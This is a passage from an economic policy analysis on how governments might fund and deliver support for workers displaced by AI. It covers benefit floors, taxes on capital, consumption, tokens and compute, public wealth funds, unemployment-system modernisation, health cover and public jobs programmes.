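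A cheaper version would pay $50 once a year and cost about $17 billion. It could keep much the same list up to date, and would save more than $180 billion a year, enough to give 12 million people $15,000 each. But people might not bother to register or report a new address for $50. Alaskans do apply for their dividend, though it is usually worth more than $1,000. The right amount is probably the smallest that gets nearly everybody onto the list, and a government could find it by testing different amounts.

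The government could also limit the payment to people with lower incomes. The economist Betsey Stevenson favours sending a "digital dividend" to the bottom and middle of the income distribution, according to the Ford School's *Society must address inevitable shift to AI-driven labor*. This would cost less than paying everybody, but the government would again need to find out who had recently lost their income, which would cause a delay that a universal list avoids.

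People who receive a small payment could protect the system from neglect in years without large job losses, but they would also make the $200 billion a year in spending hard to stop if the feared losses never came. The yearly version has most of the advantage and much less of the risk.

### When benefits run out

Even with a good payment system, a government has to decide how much to pay people who have been out of work for a long time. Unemployment insurance pays a share of a person's old wage on the assumption that they will soon earn a similar one. If jobs at that wage do not come back and the government keeps paying the same share, a former software developer would get several times as much as a former cleaner, perhaps for decades, although neither could find work.

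Marinescu argues that if joblessness is large and persistent, support should shift from insurance towards an income guarantee. One way is to move everybody gradually to a common floor. Suppose the floor is $15,000 a year and benefits start at half of former pay, with no cap. After six months, any benefit above the floor falls steadily, reaching it at 18 months.

| Former yearly pay | Yearly rate for first six months | Yearly rate after one year | Yearly rate after 18 months |
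|---|---|---|---|
| None (new graduate) | $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| $24,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| $50,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| $130,000 | $65,000 | $40,000 | $15,000 |

The floor most helps the graduate, who would get nothing from ordinary unemployment insurance, and anyone who earned less than $30,000, because half of their old pay is below $15,000. Better-paid workers lose in the long run, but they have a year and a half to find another job or reduce their costs. Some of them would object that their old jobs had paid for a larger benefit, and a government could respond by slowing the decline.

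The floor costs less than a basic income because it goes only to people without work. If 10 million people needed it, the bill would be $150 billion a year, less than the cost of paying everybody $50 a month. Spending would also rise and fall with unemployment without a new vote. However, someone who took a job paying $16,000 would be only $1,000 better off. If the payment instead fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned, that person would have $23,000, or $8,000 more than the floor pays. But the floor would then be a negative income tax, and the government would also have to pay part of it to all workers earning less than $30,000 a year.

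## Taxes, public funds and capital accounts

When many people lose their jobs, governments need more money to support them but collect less from the taxes that normally pay for that support. About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026), mostly through payroll taxes and income tax on wages.

Suppose a firm that spends $90,000 a year on a bookkeeper replaces them with an AI system that costs very little. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) puts the tax on a worker at about a third of the cost of employing them, so the government loses about $30,000 a year. The firm's profit rises by almost $90,000, but if the government collects 15 percent of that, it gets back about $13,500. It may get back less if a foreign AI company charges enough to take most of the saving. In the worst case the Windfall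 Trust has considered, displacement reduces tax revenue in rich countries by 15 percent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*.

Governments can raise taxes on the wages that remain, but only up to a point. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) derives the most that labour taxes can raise as a share of national income:

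$$\frac{R_{max}}{Y} = \frac{1-\alpha}{1+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}$$

Here α is the capital share of national income, and ε measures how much less people work when they keep less of their pay. Suppose ε is 0.5. Labour taxes could raise at most 46 percent of national income if workers received 60 percent of it, and at most 37 percent if they received 45 percent, as in the most extreme scenario for 2030. All American taxes now raise about 25 percent. Labour taxes could not raise that much if workers received less than about 29 percent, and at 29 percent the tax rate would have to be about 87 percent.

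If AI progress is fast, the first problem would probably be timing. There would be plenty of income to tax, but lawmakers might take years to adjust taxes to where it had gone. Weinzierl (2025) notes in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* that major tax changes have often come in response to economic upheaval, and sometimes late.

### Four scenarios for the federal budget

Dynan and colleagues estimate how AI would change US federal debt over 30 years if Congress did nothing in response. They start from the Congressional Budget Office's forecast, in which debt rises from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent.

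| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Fall in the number of workers | Who gets the extra income | Effect on debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising tide | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to their income | −39% of GDP |
| Rising inequality | 0.5 points | None | The richest fifth | −49% of GDP |
| Jobs lost, new jobs emerge | 0.5 points | 2% | The richest fifth | −49% of GDP |
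| Capital wins | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | −49% of GDP |

Debt ends up lower than forecast in every scenario, but it is still at least 126 percent of GDP, well above today's level. Growth that increases inequality helps the budget more than broadly shared growth does, because richer people pay a higher rate of tax.

The "capital wins" scenario has twice the extra growth of the "rising inequality" scenario but the same effect on debt. Dynan and colleagues assume that the government would collect only about 15 percent of the extra income if it all went to capital. If the richest fifth received it partly as wages, the government would collect about 26 percent, and debt would fall by 94 percent of GDP. The distribution of the gains from AI could therefore matter as much to the budget as their size.

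Part of the improvement may not be real, though. In the rising tide scenario, 30 of the 39 points come from government spending that grows more slowly than the economy. Social Security pensions rise only with prices once people have retired, so pensioners would fall behind workers. In the estimate, spending on defence, transport, research and similar programmes also shrinks relative to the economy. It took 6.1 percent of GDP in 2025 and would take only 4.5 percent by 2056, although lawmakers have kept most of it roughly steady in the past. If all spending kept pace with the extra growth, only about 9 of the 39 points would remain.

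The scenarios also leave out most of what would make a fast change expensive. In the "capital wins" scenario, the job losses build up over three decades, extra investment fully offsets the lost work, and Congress passes no new aid for the people affected. If the same 6 percent of workers lost their jobs within two years, the government would have to support them immediately, but the extra growth would have had little time to raise revenue. GDP in "capital wins" is only about 9 percent higher even after ten years.

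### Where else the money could come from

The table compares four sources of revenue that depend less on wages.

| Tax | What it distorts | How people avoid it | If AI grows slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher taxes on capital income | Saving and investment | Move profits abroad; hold shares without selling | Still raises money, but may slow growth |
| Consumption tax | Work; buying things instead of making them at home | Sell for cash without reporting it | Raises steady revenue, mostly from wage earners |
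| Tax on AI use (tokens) | Which tools firms use | Use foreign providers; run their own models | Raises little |
| Tax on computing power | Investment in data centres | Build abroad | Raises little and may delay AI's benefits |

Higher taxes on capital are probably the quickest to introduce, because tax authorities already tax capital. Economists worry that they discourage investment, but this depends on which returns the government taxes. Suppose investors need a return of 5 percent and a data centre would earn 6 percent. A 50 percent tax on the whole return leaves them 3 percent, so they don't fund it. A 50 percent tax on only the part above 5 percent leaves them 5.5 percent, so they do. Korinek and Lockwood therefore want governments to tax excess returns, such as monopoly profits, heavily where they can. Excess returns are hard to recognise, because a very high return on one AI company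 may only compensate investors for the risk that it would fail.

Excess profits may also arrive too late to pay for a fast transition. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy in which a single company sells AI. When AI first starts to replace workers, the company's profits grow more slowly than the workers' losses, so a tax on profits alone cannot cover those losses. The government also has to tax people whose pay rises because of AI, such as the engineers who build it. Once AI is productive enough, a tax on profits can cover the losses by itself.

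Taxes on capital gains are also delayed. An investor whose AI shares rise in value owes no tax on the gain until they sell, and if they die first, their heirs don't owe tax on it either. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, an American think tank, wants to tax at least some of this wealth as it builds up or when it passes to heirs, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts Unpack Proliferating AI Tax Proposals*. Without such a change, AI shares could rise sharply but bring in very little tax revenue for years.

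Korinek and Lockwood expect consumption taxes to become the main source of revenue if labour income shrinks. People who live off their wealth pay a consumption tax as well as people who live off wages, and the tax does not penalise saving. With a 25 percent tax, $100 buys goods that cost $80 before tax. Someone who saves the $100 for a year at 10 percent interest has $110, which buys goods that cost $88 before tax, or 10 percent more. If the government instead took half of the interest, the saver would gain only 5 percent.

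Dynan and colleagues point out that a consumption tax would still apply to extraordinary gains investors had already made, once they spent the money. Starting late would therefore do less harm than with an income tax. But very rich people spend only a small part of their wealth each year, so the revenue would come in slowly. Countries that already have a value-added tax could raise its rate at short notice, whereas the United States has no federal value-added tax and would have to create one.

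Korinek and Lockwood calculate that a consumption tax would need a rate of 37.5 percent to replace all current American taxes. At a rate that high, more sellers would hide their sales and more people would do things for themselves, such as washing dishes by hand instead of buying a dishwasher. If AI progress were slow, most people would still live on wages, and the tax would fall hardest on poorer households, which spend most of what they earn. The government could offset this with payments to everyone or by exempting a moderate amount of spending.

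Taxes on AI use appeal to people who want the technology to pay for the damage it does, and some supporters also want them to slow AI down. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* describes several proposals from 2026. The investor Mark Cuban suggested a federal charge on each token, the small piece of text that a language model reads or writes. Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo suggested adding 10 percent to what customers pay for tokens, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested taking 3 percent of the revenue from model use.

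A fixed charge per token would be arbitrary. A million tokens might be spam or valuable legal analysis, and the same content takes two to three times as many tokens in Mandarin as in English, according to David Friedman, as summarised by The AI Daily Brief. Taxing a percentage of the price avoids most of this problem, but policymakers must still decide whose use to tax. Korinek and Lockwood would tax only consumers, because a tax on business use raises costs at every stage of production. *Position* (2026), which argues for more research into token taxes, also treats them as a form of consumption tax. But a firm that replaces a bookkeeper with AI is a business user, so a tax limited to consumers would miss the lost tax revenue that most supporters want it to replace. Korinek and Lockwood would collect that money later through a general consumption tax, when people spend the firm's profits.

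Taxes on AI use would not raise enough by themselves to support large numbers of jobless people. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, cites an optimistic projection of $1.4 trillion in AI spending next year and argues that even a 100 percent tax on it would not cover the federal deficit. A 3 percent levy on the whole amount would raise $42 billion, less than a third of the $150 billion a year needed to pay 10 million people $15,000 each. The levy would raise more as AI spread, but revenue might not grow as fast as the number of people who need help.

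Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, find that taxing AI becomes optimal when office and other cognitive workers start to consider switching to manual jobs. This would be a more useful trigger for the tax than a calendar date, and statistics on job changes could partly track it.

Taxes on computing power fall on the investment itself, often before it has earned anything. Korinek and Lockwood compare them to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Senator Ron Wyden has proposed a tax on the total sales of data centre operators. The Tax Foundation, a think tank, criticises the proposal because such taxes pile up along the chain of production. If three firms in a chain each paid 5 percent and passed it on, the final price would rise by almost 16 percent. The case for taxing computing power would be stronger in a more distant future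 if AI systems ran companies themselves and reinvested nearly everything they earned, leaving little profit or human spending to tax.

Bunn and Muresiano (2026), in *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, reject the idea that the tax code should prepare for an AI upheaval. They are probably right that slow change does not require new taxes. Even Korinek and Lockwood think current tax systems are fairly well placed in some ways, since most rich countries already tax consumption and company profits. But a government that follows Bunn and Muresiano's advice would need to be able to raise those taxes quickly.

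### Owning a share of the gains

A government that taxes profits already has something like a stake in every company. Dynan and colleagues give several reasons why owning shares might work better. Companies use many methods to reduce their taxes so that more is left for shareholders, and the government would be one of those shareholders. A later Congress could cut a tax rate with a narrow majority, whereas giving up shares would face larger political and legal obstacles. People may also see income from shares as something they have earned.

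Owning shares in AI companies is particularly useful to countries without large AI companies of their own. In the British scenario in which most of the profits from AI go abroad, the government could not easily tax those profits, but it could own some of the foreign companies' shares. Its consumption taxes would also apply to British residents' spending on AI.

How widely the gains from automation are owned may also affect whether households benefit at all. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) models an economy in which automation can raise or lower total consumption. Consumption falls when ownership is concentrated, low-skilled work is very exposed to automation and existing equipment becomes obsolete quickly, and it rises when ownership is broader and productivity gains are larger. A rough comparison with American data puts the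 current economy near the boundary between these cases. The model compares stable long-run states, so it can't show how bad the years in between would be.

A public wealth fund, also called a sovereign wealth fund, is a pool of investments that the state owns. Its value depends on how the government pays for it and what the fund buys. A government that borrows to buy shares profits only if they return more than the interest on the debt, and taxpayers cover any loss. A fund that buys only publicly traded shares could miss much of the growth in AI, since private companies now hold 19 percent of American corporate capital, up from 8 percent in 2000. But investments in private companies are harder to manage and more likely to produce embarrassing losses.

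### Before and after investors price in the gains

A wealth fund can protect against AI's effect on wages only if it buys before investors expect the gains. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of an AI boom. A share will be worth $300 if the boom happens and $50 if it does not. Ignoring interest and any reward for taking risk, the share should cost

$$0.2 \times 300 + 0.8 \times 50 = 100$$

dollars today. A fund that buys at $100 gains $200 in the boom and loses $50 otherwise. On average it makes nothing, but it gets the money in the future where wages fall and the government needs it. In that sense the possible loss of $50 is like an insurance premium.

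If investors think the chance of a boom is 60 percent, the share costs $200, so the fund gains only $100 in the boom and loses $150 otherwise. Once everyone knows that the boom has arrived, the share costs $300 and the fund gains nothing by buying it. One of the triggers that Dynan and colleagues suggest would start public purchases when the capital share of income passed a set level, but by then share prices would probably reflect most of the change. A trigger suits unemployment benefits, which are worth as much after the shock as before it, but a fund needs to buy small amounts regularly from the start.

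Investors may already expect large gains from AI. According to a paper summarised by the Windfall Trust, technology companies' spending on data centres makes sense only if they expect productivity in the AI sector to rise by about 170 percent. The companies could be wrong, or they could be overspending to stay ahead of each other.

If they are wrong, AI shares could fall sharply. If a fund put $100 billion into AI companies and their shares then lost a quarter of their value, the fund would have $75 billion left. If it had borrowed the money, it would still owe the full $100 billion. A fund that spread its purchases over ten years and across the whole economy would probably lose much less, but it would also gain less from an AI boom.

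The same risk applies to payments that depend on AI wealth. South Korea's prime minister has proposed linking a basic income to taxes on such wealth. The payment would grow if AI made its owners rich, but it could shrink in a crash, when people are more likely to lose their jobs.

### Accounts for individuals

Governments could also give the shares to people directly. Dynan and colleagues describe designs that differ in how much control the owner has. In the most restrictive, each person receives a claim on a public wealth fund that they cannot sell and that pays them an income in old age. In the most flexible, each new adult receives shares in a fund that tracks the whole stock market and can sell them at any time, perhaps with a penalty. The restrictive accounts protect people from bad decisions, but someone who lost their job at 40 could not use the money. Accounts that people could draw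 on after certain events, such as a long period without work, would be a reasonable compromise.

Accounts need time to grow, whatever their design. An account that starts with $1,000 and earns 7 percent a year is worth $1,000 × 1.07ⁿ after n years. The last column shows how much the government would have to deposit at the start to provide $15,000 a year, if the owner withdraws 4 percent of the account each year.

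| Time since the deposit | Value of $1,000 | Deposit needed for $15,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $1,225 | about $306,000 |
| 10 years | $1,967 | about $191,000 |
| 30 years | $7,612 | about $49,000 |

An account that has had 30 years to grow could provide useful extra income, particularly if the government or the owner kept adding to it. After three years, a balance of $1,225 would replace about nine days of pay for a bookkeeper who earned $50,000 a year. Even if a boom in AI shares tripled the original $1,000, the account would replace only about three weeks of pay. Accounts therefore hedge against a slow shift of income to capital but not against losing a job soon.

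The same money would help displaced workers more in a fast transition if the government kept it in one fund. Depositing $1,000 for each of about 340 million Americans would cost $340 billion. After three years at 7 percent, a single fund of that size would be worth about $416 billion, enough to give 10 million displaced workers more than $41,000 each. With individual accounts, most of that money would belong to people who still had jobs. But a single fund is easier for politicians to raid, and people may defend it less strongly than an account in their own name.

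### Pledges made in advance

Under a windfall clause, an AI company promises to share its profits widely if they become exceptionally large. For example, a company could promise to give away 20 percent of any yearly profit above $500 billion. If it earned $200 billion, it would owe nothing, and if it earned $1 trillion, it would owe $100 billion. The promise costs little today, so companies may accept it more readily than a tax, and it would not discourage ordinary investment. Korinek and Lockwood include windfall clauses among the measures that governments and companies could prepare now.

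The main weakness is that AI can displace millions of workers without producing a windfall for any one company. If AI companies compete hard, they keep prices low and most of the gains go to the firms that use their models. A company can also reinvest what it earns and report little profit. Jackson and Kanik's model suggests that even a monopolist's profits would be too small at first to cover workers' losses. If the change is fast, a clause like this would therefore probably pay nothing in the first few years. Signing is also voluntary, so companies that refuse gain an advantage over those that sign. Governments should not plan on receiving these payments.

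### The dispute over government stakes

The United States is now debating how many shares in AI companies the government should own, as well as whether it should own any. President Trump said in June 2026 that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*). OpenAI proposed donating shares to a public wealth fund, while Anthropic stayed out. In July, news emerged that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had suggested that each leading AI company give 5 percent of its shares (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Senator Bernie Sanders wants 50 percent, which *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) values at $7 trillion.

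If 50 percent is worth $7 trillion, 5 percent is worth about $700 billion, or roughly $2,000 for each American. That is a large sum for a company to give away but too little to replace many wages. The government also could not raise that much by selling quickly, because the sale would push down the price.

A common objection is that the government would own shares in the companies it regulates, a conflict that Abdullahi (2026) raises in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. If a new safety rule reduced the value of those companies by 10 percent, the government would lose $70 billion with a 5 percent stake and $700 billion with a 50 percent stake. It already loses some tax when a rule reduces profits, but that loss is smaller and comes out of a much broader tax base. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies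 may want the government as a shareholder, as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits.

Sanders points to the funds in Norway and Alaska as precedents. Cameron replies that AI companies are very different from the industries that pay for such funds. This is a fair point, since oil under a piece of land stays valuable for decades, while today's leading AI company could lose its position within a few years.

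Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics overlook how public ownership could benefit civic life. The LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* proposes a tax that AI companies would pay in shares instead of cash and warns that the alternative may be corrupt private deals. A tax would at least apply the same published rule to every company, so none could trade shares for favourable treatment. But Congress would have to define an AI company, which is difficult when banks, retailers and carmakers all use the technology. Requiring shares from every large company would avoid that problem and also capture gains at firms that use AI. A fund that held these shares without voting them would have less influence over the companies, but also less reason to protect any one of them.

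## Payment systems, public services and public jobs

Taxes and public funds can raise money for displaced workers, but a public office has to find those workers, decide how much each one should get and send the money. If one of these steps takes three months, the help takes at least three months to arrive, however generous the law is. In the United States, 53 state and territorial agencies do this work for unemployment insurance, and each has its own rules and software.

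### When 30 million people claimed at once

The pandemic tested these agencies harder than any earlier recession. About 2 million Americans a week claimed unemployment benefits in February 2020 and 30 million in May and June, according to *Lessons Learned from Expanded Unemployment Insurance during COVID-19* (Ganong, Greig and colleagues, 2022). On 27 March, Congress added $600 a week to every benefit and extended cover to self-employed people and others who normally don't qualify. The first $600 supplement reached a claimant 25 days later, and the first payment to newly covered workers took 38 days.

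Many people waited longer than that. By the end of April, states had paid 47 percent of the claims filed that year, and by the end of August only 56 percent. Some of the unpaid claims came from people who did not qualify, but delays hurt those who did. Workers who waited a month longer than others cut their spending by 10 percentage points more.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that states made about 97 percent of first payments within 21 days in March 2020 but only 52 percent in June. The figure was 52 percent again in October 2021, long after the peak. A backlog can keep payments late even after claims fall. Suppose a state normally receives 10,000 claims a week and can process 20,000. If 40,000 arrive every week for eight weeks, 160,000 claims are still waiting at the end. Someone who applies at that point has to wait eight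 weeks, and once claims return to normal, the state needs 16 weeks to clear the queue.

Lawmakers wanted to replace a larger share of each person's old wage, but many states' old software could not calculate a different supplement for each claimant. Congress therefore chose $600 for everyone. Half of the recipients got at least 145 percent of their old pay, and a typical worker in the lowest-paid fifth got more than 200 percent.

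To pay faster, many states dropped checks, such as asking former employers why a worker had left. That check was impossible for self-employed people, who had no employer. Improper payments, which include honest mistakes as well as fraud, rose from $8.0 billion in fiscal year 2020 to $78.1 billion in 2021, according to GAO. Spending grew almost fivefold, and the improper payment rate doubled from 9.2 to 18.9 percent. At the 2020 rate, improper payments would have reached about $38 billion in 2021, so the higher rate accounts for about $40 billion. GAO later estimated that criminals stole at least $100 billion from unemployment programmes during the pandemic, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2024).

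AI layoffs would probably not produce a surge in unemployment claims as large as the one in spring 2020, when more than 6 million Americans filed in a single week. If unemployment rose by 0.3 percentage points a month, about half a million more people would be out of work each month. But payments can be late without a surge. The Massachusetts auditor found that the state's unemployment agency had failed to pay people on time even in a fairly stable job market (Wolman, 2026, *Mass. unemployment agency ‘mismanaged’ call center performance, ‘failed’ to quickly pay claimants*).

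New programmes are also harder to deliver than expansions of existing ones. In 2020, people on regular unemployment insurance typically waited about three weeks for their first payment, while people on the new programme for the self-employed waited six or seven. A government that waited for mass layoffs before creating wage insurance, or benefits for graduates who have never had a job, would repeat the slowest part of the pandemic response. Ganong and colleagues suggest keeping a permanent version of the programme for the self-employed, so that states can work out the procedures while unemployment is low.

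### Countries that paid within days

Brazil passed its emergency aid law on 2 April 2020 and made the first payments a week later. About 68 million people eventually received the aid, which started at 600 reais a month (roughly $115). The government used an existing register of poor households and let other people apply through a phone app. A state-owned bank opened free digital accounts for people who had no account. On 26 March, India announced payments of 500 rupees a month (less than $7) for three months to women with basic bank accounts. It began the transfers in early April and reached about 200 million women.

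Both countries already had the parts of a payment system that take a long time to build. India had spent years opening these accounts and linking many of them to national identity numbers. In the United States, the federal tax authority had many households' bank details from their tax returns. It began sending stimulus payments about two weeks after the law passed, while most people who had claimed unemployment benefits were still waiting.

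The comparison makes the faster systems look somewhat better than they were, because a flat payment is much easier to calculate than a share of a lost wage. Paying quickly also led to errors. Brazil paid many people who did not qualify, including serving soldiers, and Indian women without the right kind of account got nothing. Many countries could not have done even this. Only 52 percent of the world's population has any form of social protection, according to International Labour Organization figures cited by Anthropic.

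### Identity, claims software and wage records

A fast payment needs a reliable way to tell people apart and a bank account or card for each one. Neither GAO nor Ganong and colleagues give a cost for linking identities to accounts or cards across the United States, and the Indian example suggests it takes years. The link would be useful even without AI job losses, because governments also pay pensions, tax refunds and disaster relief. But that doesn't automatically make it a no-regret measure, meaning one worth its cost in every future. A single register of names and bank accounts would attract thieves, and a government could use it to watch people or cut off their payments. These risks would be smaller if people could see and correct their own entries and officials could use the register only to make payments.

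The costs of claims software are better known. GAO's 2023 review of eight states found that the six still replacing their systems expected the work to take two to seven years. Those with complete estimates expected to pay $35 million to $85 million each.

| State | Period | Cost | Result by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | 2012–2018 | $90 million | Finished |
| Pennsylvania | 2015–2021 | $32 million | Finished, for benefits and appeals only |
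| Texas | 2018–2024 (planned) | $76 million | Unfinished |
| Nevada | 2021–2025 (planned) | $72 million | Unfinished; replaces a system completed in 2015 |

If all 53 agencies each paid $35 million to $85 million, the total would be between $1.9 billion and $4.5 billion. New York's new system cost $188 million (Wooten, 2026, *New York replacing decades-old unemployment system; temporary shutdown will delay payments*). If every agency paid that much, the total would be about $10 billion, still only a quarter of the $40 billion that the higher error rate cost in fiscal 2021.

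In a quiet year the savings are smaller but still useful. Unemployment insurance made about $5.6 billion in improper payments in fiscal 2025, an error rate of 14.9 percent (Miller 2026, *Improper payments rose to $183B in 2025*). Reducing the rate to 10 percent would save about $1.8 billion a year, enough to pay back $10 billion in five or six years. Software alone might not achieve this, since some errors come from claimants who do not look for work, which a new computer system cannot easily detect.

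Replacing a whole system is also risky. Wyoming, Colorado, Arizona and North Dakota tried to build one together, but their contractor could not deliver a version that satisfied them, and only Wyoming stayed until the end. Switching systems can also interrupt payments. New York planned to close its entire unemployment system for nine to 12 days in November 2026 while it moved more than 5 billion records, according to *NY unemployment recipients brace for delays during system upgrade* (Campbell and Chen, 2026). About 106,000 people were claiming benefits at the time. A closure like that would do far more harm during a wave of layoffs.

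The two finished projects each took about six years, so a state that started today would probably finish after 2030. Smaller repairs are faster. Starting in 2021, the Labor Department sent teams of specialists to 36 states, where they made more than 350 recommendations that states could carry out within a year, according to The Century Foundation's *Our Unemployment System Needs Modernizing. Trump Is Doing the Opposite*. New Jersey's new application form takes most people less than 30 minutes, compared with an average of three hours for the old one, and other states can reuse its code. Such repairs are the clearest no-regret measure in this group because they are cheap, quick and helpful in any recession.

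The United States has nevertheless cut the money for them. Congress provided $2 billion in 2021 and took back half in 2023. In May 2025 the Labor Department began telling states to return unspent money. More money would not solve everything, though. The department's inspector general is investigating how states used $204 million of the modernisation funds, according to Miller.

Wage records are the third part of the delivery system. Most American employers report each worker's pay to the state only once a quarter, so an agency can take months to learn that a claimant has a new job. Between July 2015 and March 2020, about 29 percent of improper payments by value involved people who had gone back to work or misreported their earnings. British employers report pay to the tax authority on or before each payday, and in 2020 the government used these reports to check claims under its furlough pay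 scheme.

Payday records would also make other measures easier to run. Officials running wage insurance must know a worker's old and new wages, and those running a benefit that shrinks as earnings rise need recent figures to avoid large repayments later. The main cost would fall on small employers without payroll software, and the records would still miss most self-employed people. Whether payday records are a no-regret measure depends on how cheaply small firms can comply, which a state could test with volunteers.

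### Statistics on AI and jobs

Even with perfect payment systems, a government needs other data to learn why people are losing work. National surveys can miss losses among young workers in a few occupations, and they collect little information about how employers use AI. Anthropic wants regular surveys about AI, more money for statistical agencies, and rules requiring AI companies and other firms to report how they use AI and how it affects their workers. It already publishes figures on how people use its models, but acknowledges that data from a single company is incomplete.

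Anthropic also proposes a small government unit that would track AI's spread through each sector, test whether institutions could cope with a shock, and warn officials when a response may be needed. It compares the unit to the Council of Economic Advisers, the White House body that Congress created in the 1940s for the transition from war to peace. At $250,000 per person, a 50-person unit would cost $12.5 million a year, about 40 percent of the price of the cheapest claims system in GAO's review.

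The unit would be useful even if AI displaced few people, because better data could stop a government from spending heavily on a problem that does not exist. It would be much more useful if it started soon, because a survey that begins in 2027 would miss how many people earlier adopters of AI employed for each task before they adopted it. Linking the answers to wage records would let researchers compare firms that use AI with similar firms that do not, as the Banque de France has begun to do.

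The unit's tests might be as valuable as its statistics. Before the pandemic, few states had checked whether their systems could handle a large volume of claims. A yearly exercise in which each state processes invented claims at ten times its normal volume would reveal some weak points for very little money.

The hard part is protecting the data from political pressure. In August 2025, President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report. A unit inside the White House would be even easier to silence, and politicians would have more reason to try if its figures also triggered large payments. It would be safer for an independent statistical agency to publish the data on a fixed schedule.

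### Health cover without a job

About half of Americans get health insurance through their own or a relative's employer, so a layoff can end a family's coverage as well as its pay. Federal law lets most laid-off workers keep their plan for up to 18 months, but they may have to pay the full price plus a 2 percent fee. For a family plan that costs $2,000 a month, that comes to $2,040. If the worker gets $500 a week in unemployment benefits, or about $2,170 a month, the family would have about $130 a month left for everything else.

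Other routes to coverage include subsidised private plans and Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. But in some states, adults with no income and no children qualify for neither. A 2025 law also requires states, from 2027, to make many adults on Medicaid show that they work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month. A rule like that would work poorly if jobs stayed scarce, because many people would be unable to find the work.

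Health cover that does not depend on a job helps whether AI progress is fast or slow. If progress is fast, it removes one of the largest bills that displaced people face. If progress is slow, it protects freelancers who never had insurance and people whose employers cut their hours below the threshold for it. It also lets people leave a shrinking occupation to retrain without losing their cover. Countries such as Britain already have this protection, because residents can use a public health service whether or not they work.

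At Partnership on AI's July workshop with the Windfall Trust, participants in the American discussions favoured building universal services by expanding Medicare, the public insurance for people over 65, and Social Security, because there might be no time to create new programmes in the Fast scenario. Medicare already has contracts with hospitals and a system for paying them. Even when it was new, it covered about 19 million people within a year of the law's signing in July 1965.

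Universal health cover is too expensive to call a no-regret measure without qualification. Someone who expects AI to change little and likes the current system would reasonably count the tax increase as a loss. Covering only displaced workers would cost much less. The federal government did something similar in 2021, when it paid the full price of laid-off workers' old employer plans for six months. If cover costs $9,000 a person per year, insuring 10 million displaced workers for a year would cost $90 billion, and the spending would fall as they found jobs. This narrower version fails when joblessness lasts for years, or when people who need cover never had an employer's plan.

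### Public jobs

If private employers no longer need enough workers, governments can hire people themselves. The usual precedent is the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's response to the Great Depression. The Works Progress Administration, which built roads, schools and parks, employed about 3.3 million people at its peak in 1938, or roughly 6 percent of the labour force. The Civilian Conservation Corps hired about 3 million people over nine years, mostly young men who planted trees and fought erosion, but it rarely had more than half a million at once.

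Public hiring can be very fast. The Civil Works Administration, a temporary programme, started in November 1933 and employed about 4 million people by January 1934. It grew this quickly partly because it took many workers straight from existing relief rolls, so the government already knew who they were. The work also required little training and often little equipment beyond a shovel. A modern road crew is much smaller and uses expensive machines, and an unemployed bookkeeper would need training to operate an excavator.

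Care work is closer to the old conditions, because it needs many people and little equipment. Federal rules require home health aides to have at least 75 hours of training, so a bookkeeper could qualify in a few weeks, whereas becoming a nurse takes years. Anthropic proposes spending part of any surplus from AI on such work, both because the United States is short of staff in these jobs and because people who want paid work should be able to find it. It recognises that the second reason is a value judgement. It would also pay states to make licensed occupations easier to enter, for example by recognising licences from other states, because about 24 percent of American workers hold a licence or certificate.

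Six percent of today's labour force is about 10 million people. If one experienced worker can supervise ten new ones, a programme of that size needs a million supervisors, and care programmes would have to take most of theirs from hospitals and agencies that are already short of staff. Some displaced office workers would also be bad at the work or dislike it, which matters more when the job is washing a frail person than when it is digging a ditch. A programme that grew over several years could train its own supervisors, but one that had to hire 10 million people in a few months probably could not.

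The effect also depends on how scarce jobs are. If the government pays aides more than private agencies do, some will leave the agencies. When many people are out of work, others can fill their old jobs, so total employment rises. In a slow change with low unemployment, the agencies might find no replacements, and their clients would lose care. Public jobs therefore suit only a large and lasting fall in demand for workers, unless they fill posts that are already vacant. Even then, care jobs may eventually be automated, since robots also improve in the Fast scenario.

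In *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (The American Prospect, 2026), Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposes a mass employment programme inspired by the Works Progress Administration. He wants a tax on AI providers, based on the tokens that customers use and the computing power behind them, with a higher rate for AI that large corporations use. The government would adjust the rate so that the programme creates jobs as fast as AI eliminates them. The model for this adjustment is the Universal Service Fund, which uses a fee that changes every quarter to subsidise telephones for poorer households.

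Unlike a tax on profits, the tax would raise money even if firms dismiss workers before AI companies make a profit. Casar also welcomes the possibility that it would slow AI adoption. But it would be hard to fund one public job for every job lost this way. Suppose a public job costs $45,000 a year, including pay and materials, and a firm replaces a bookkeeper with an AI system that costs $3,000 a year. A 30 percent tax on the system raises $900, so it takes 50 such replacements to fund one public job. AI use that displaces nobody would add revenue, but 10 million public jobs would cost $450 billion a year, nearly a third of the $1.4 trillion in AI spending next year under the Cato Institute's optimistic projection.

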